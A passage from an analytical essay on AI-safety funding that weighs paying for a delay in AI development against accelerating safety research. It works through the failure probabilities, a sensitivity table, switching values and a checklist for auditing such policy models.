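The 60 percent is the least certain of these. In Gan's model, a lab that halves the share of its computing power used for capability research would reach TED-AI 7.5 months late if its total computing power stayed fixed. Because the total doubles every six months, the lab is only 4.1 months late, so about 55 percent of the delay remains. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week postponement implies that only about 6 percent of that delay lasts. The AI Futures Project warns that an international halt could leave a lot of computing power unused, and that progress could be very fast once the agreement ended.

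### The calculation

The funder first adds the lag to the expected gap. On average, developers will start using the solution 3.5 years too late, so the chance of failure is Φ(3.5/3), or 87.8 percent.

Of the one-year delay, 0.6 years last. The solution date slips by 0.3 of that, so the gap closes by

$$1 \times 0.6 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.42\ \text{years}$$

The chance of failure falls to Φ(3.08/3), or 84.8 percent. From unrounded figures, that is a cut of 3.1 percentage points.

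Safety acceleration closes the gap by the full half year. This lowers the chance of failure by 3.7 points, to Φ(3/3), or 84.1 percent. Multiplying the number of years by which each option closes the gap by the density of the gap at zero, 6.7 points per year, gives slightly smaller reductions of 2.8 points for delay and 3.4 points for safety acceleration.

The delay also makes people wait 0.6 years longer for the benefits of AI. At the death rate implied by *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, about 37 million people die in that time. AI would have saved them only if it went well, and the chance of that with the delay is 15 percent, so the expected loss is about 5.7 million lives. That is 0.07 percent of the world's population, which lowers the value of the delay from 3.06 to 2.99 points.

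Without counting forgone benefits, the delay is the better purchase only if it costs less than about 83 percent as much as the acceleration (3.06/3.70). Counting them lowers the limit to 81 percent. At the hypothetical price of $400 million a year used earlier, half a year of acceleration costs $200 million, so the funder should pay at most about $162 million for a delay that is certain to be announced. If the campaign raises the chance of that announcement by only five percentage points, the limit is about $8 million.

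The funder should also consider a third option, removing the half-year deployment lag. This would cut the chance of failure by 3.7 points too, and might need only some checks on training runs and an agreement to share methods.

With enough money, the funder could pay for both the delay and the acceleration. Together they narrow the gap by 0.92 years and cut the chance of failure by 7.3 percentage points, more than the 6.8 points their separate effects add up to. The combined effect is larger because each narrows the gap, which makes the other more valuable.

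### Which inputs reverse the ranking

The table changes one input at a time. Forgone benefits have not been subtracted from the benefits shown. The last column gives the most the delay can cost, as a percentage of the acceleration's price, and still be the better purchase.

| Change | Cut from delay (points) | Cut from acceleration (points) | Highest price for delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.1 | 3.7 | 83% |
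| Expected gap of 0 years | 5.6 | 6.6 | 84% |
| Expected gap of 6 years | 0.6 | 0.8 | 82% |
| No deployment lag | 3.6 | 4.4 | 83% |
| Standard deviation of 1 year | 0.08 | 0.11 | 72% |
| Standard deviation of 10 years | 1.6 | 1.9 | 84% |
| All of the delay lasts | 5.4 | 3.7 | 145% |
| 6% of the delay lasts | 0.3 | 3.7 | 8% |
| k of 0 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 122% |
| k of 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 58% |
| Acceleration of 3 months | 3.1 | 1.8 | 173% |
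| Acceleration of 1 year | 3.1 | 8.1 | 38% |

The expected gap, the lag and the standard deviation greatly affect how large the benefits are, but not which option is better. Both options shift the same curve, so the one that closes more of the gap reduces the chance of failure more. Two funders who disagree sharply about how likely catastrophe is can therefore still agree on which option to fund, though they might disagree about whether either is worth the money.

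Forgone benefits are an exception, because they count only against the delay and grow with the chance of success. If the funder expected the solution to arrive seven years early instead of three years late, the delay would cut the chance of failure by 0.46 points, but forgone benefits would offset 0.45 points of that. The acceleration would cut the chance of failure by 0.53 points, with no forgone benefits to subtract.

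The funder can calculate an input's switching value to find out how much that input has to change before the decision changes. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) defines this as the value at which an option stops being value for money. In its example, a project with a planned initial investment of £2 million remains worthwhile until the investment reaches £2.582 million, about 29 percent more than planned.

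A switching value is the value of an input at which the two options are equally good for the funder at the same price. The delay is better than the acceleration if more than 71 percent of it lasts, or more than 73 percent once forgone benefits are counted. It is also better if k is below 0.17, or if the research programme gains less than five months instead of six.

All three switching values are close to the funder's inputs, and the evidence is far too weak to tell whether the true values are above or below them. In Lifland's projections, the share of the delay that lasts ranges from about 6 percent for the postponed training run to about 200 percent for a 14-day waiting period for every new model. So the funder cannot rank "a one-year delay" against safety research without knowing what kind of delay it is.

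The dependence share, k, is almost as uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if development slows but continues, researchers have longer to use each generation of AI systems. This is a reason to expect a low k. But k could be much higher than 0.3 if the remaining work needs models nobody has built yet.

Gan compares taking resources for extra safety research from customers with taking them from capability research, and the result shows how a switching value can reveal a weak conclusion. In the main case, where customers can use all the computing power that capability research eventually frees, taking the resources from customers is cheaper. The answer reverses if capability research uses more than 64 percent of a lab's computing power. Gan assumes 50 percent, but also cites Anthropic's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to uses other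 than serving paying customers. Based on those accounts, taking some of the resources from capability research is cheaper.

### Changing several inputs at once

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third changed one input at a time. They consider this adequate only for linear models, in which changing one input has the same effect whatever the others are. With ten inputs, changing one at a time leaves more than 99 percent of the possible combinations unexplored.

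The funder's model is not linear. Making all of the delay last adds 2.3 points to the delay's benefit, and setting k to 0 adds 1.5. Doing both adds 5.0, because setting k to 0 has a larger effect when more of the delay lasts. With both changes, the delay cuts the chance of failure by 8.1 points, over twice as much as the acceleration. Changes can also cancel out. If all of the delay lasts but k is 0.5, the gap closes by exactly half a year and the two options reduce the chance of failure equally.

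A better test lets the uncertain inputs vary at the same time. Suppose the share that lasts is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 100 percent and k anything from 0 to 0.6, independently of each other. The averages are still 60 percent and 0.3, and the average benefit of the delay is still about 3.1 points. The delay now closes more of the gap than the acceleration in 32 percent of cases, but at equal prices the funder should still choose the acceleration.

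The independence assumption may also be wrong. A strict ban on all training might produce a lasting delay but stop a lot of safety research. Under a looser rule, safety research might continue as before, but workarounds might undo most of the delay. Long-lasting delays would then tend to come with a high k, and delaying would be the better choice less often than 32 percent of the time.

### Checking someone else's calculation

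Few readers will be able to rerun a model like this, but they can check it for signs of error. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) gives seven rules for examining models used in policymaking, which include looking for hidden assumptions and for understated uncertainty.

One of their examples is PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. Its organisers publish a standard error for each country's score, but this figure omits other sources of error, such as which pupils schools exclude. An honest result might be that a country ranks somewhere between fifth and twentieth. Similarly, a funder who reports that acceleration beats delay by 3.7 points to 3.1 should add that the order could easily be reversed.

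The source of each number also matters. Gan states which inputs are assumed or taken from the AI Futures Project's example, but someone quoting only the results could easily present them as estimates. Even a careful model leaves things out, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

These checks cover the mistakes most likely to change the answer:

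| Check | Sign that it has failed |
| --- | --- |
| Both dates refer to the same AI system | The evidence for the solution date comes from much weaker models than the one that is supposed to be dangerous |
| The delay is a net delay | Its length is the same as in the announcement |
| The analyst has considered k | A year of delay is worth exactly a year of acceleration, and nobody has explained why safety research would continue at full speed |
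| The gap has a spread | The value of an extra year always rises with the probability of catastrophe |
| Forgone benefits count only where AI would have gone well | The full 62 million deaths a year count against delay, even though the analyst thinks catastrophe is likely |
| Both prices include the same people's costs | The price of delay is a campaign budget, while the price of acceleration is the full cost of the research |
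| Each input has a source or a label saying that somebody made it up | A figure offered as an example in one document is an estimate in the next |
| The sensitivity test could have changed the ranking | The analyst varied only the gap, the lag and the spread, then called the ranking robust |
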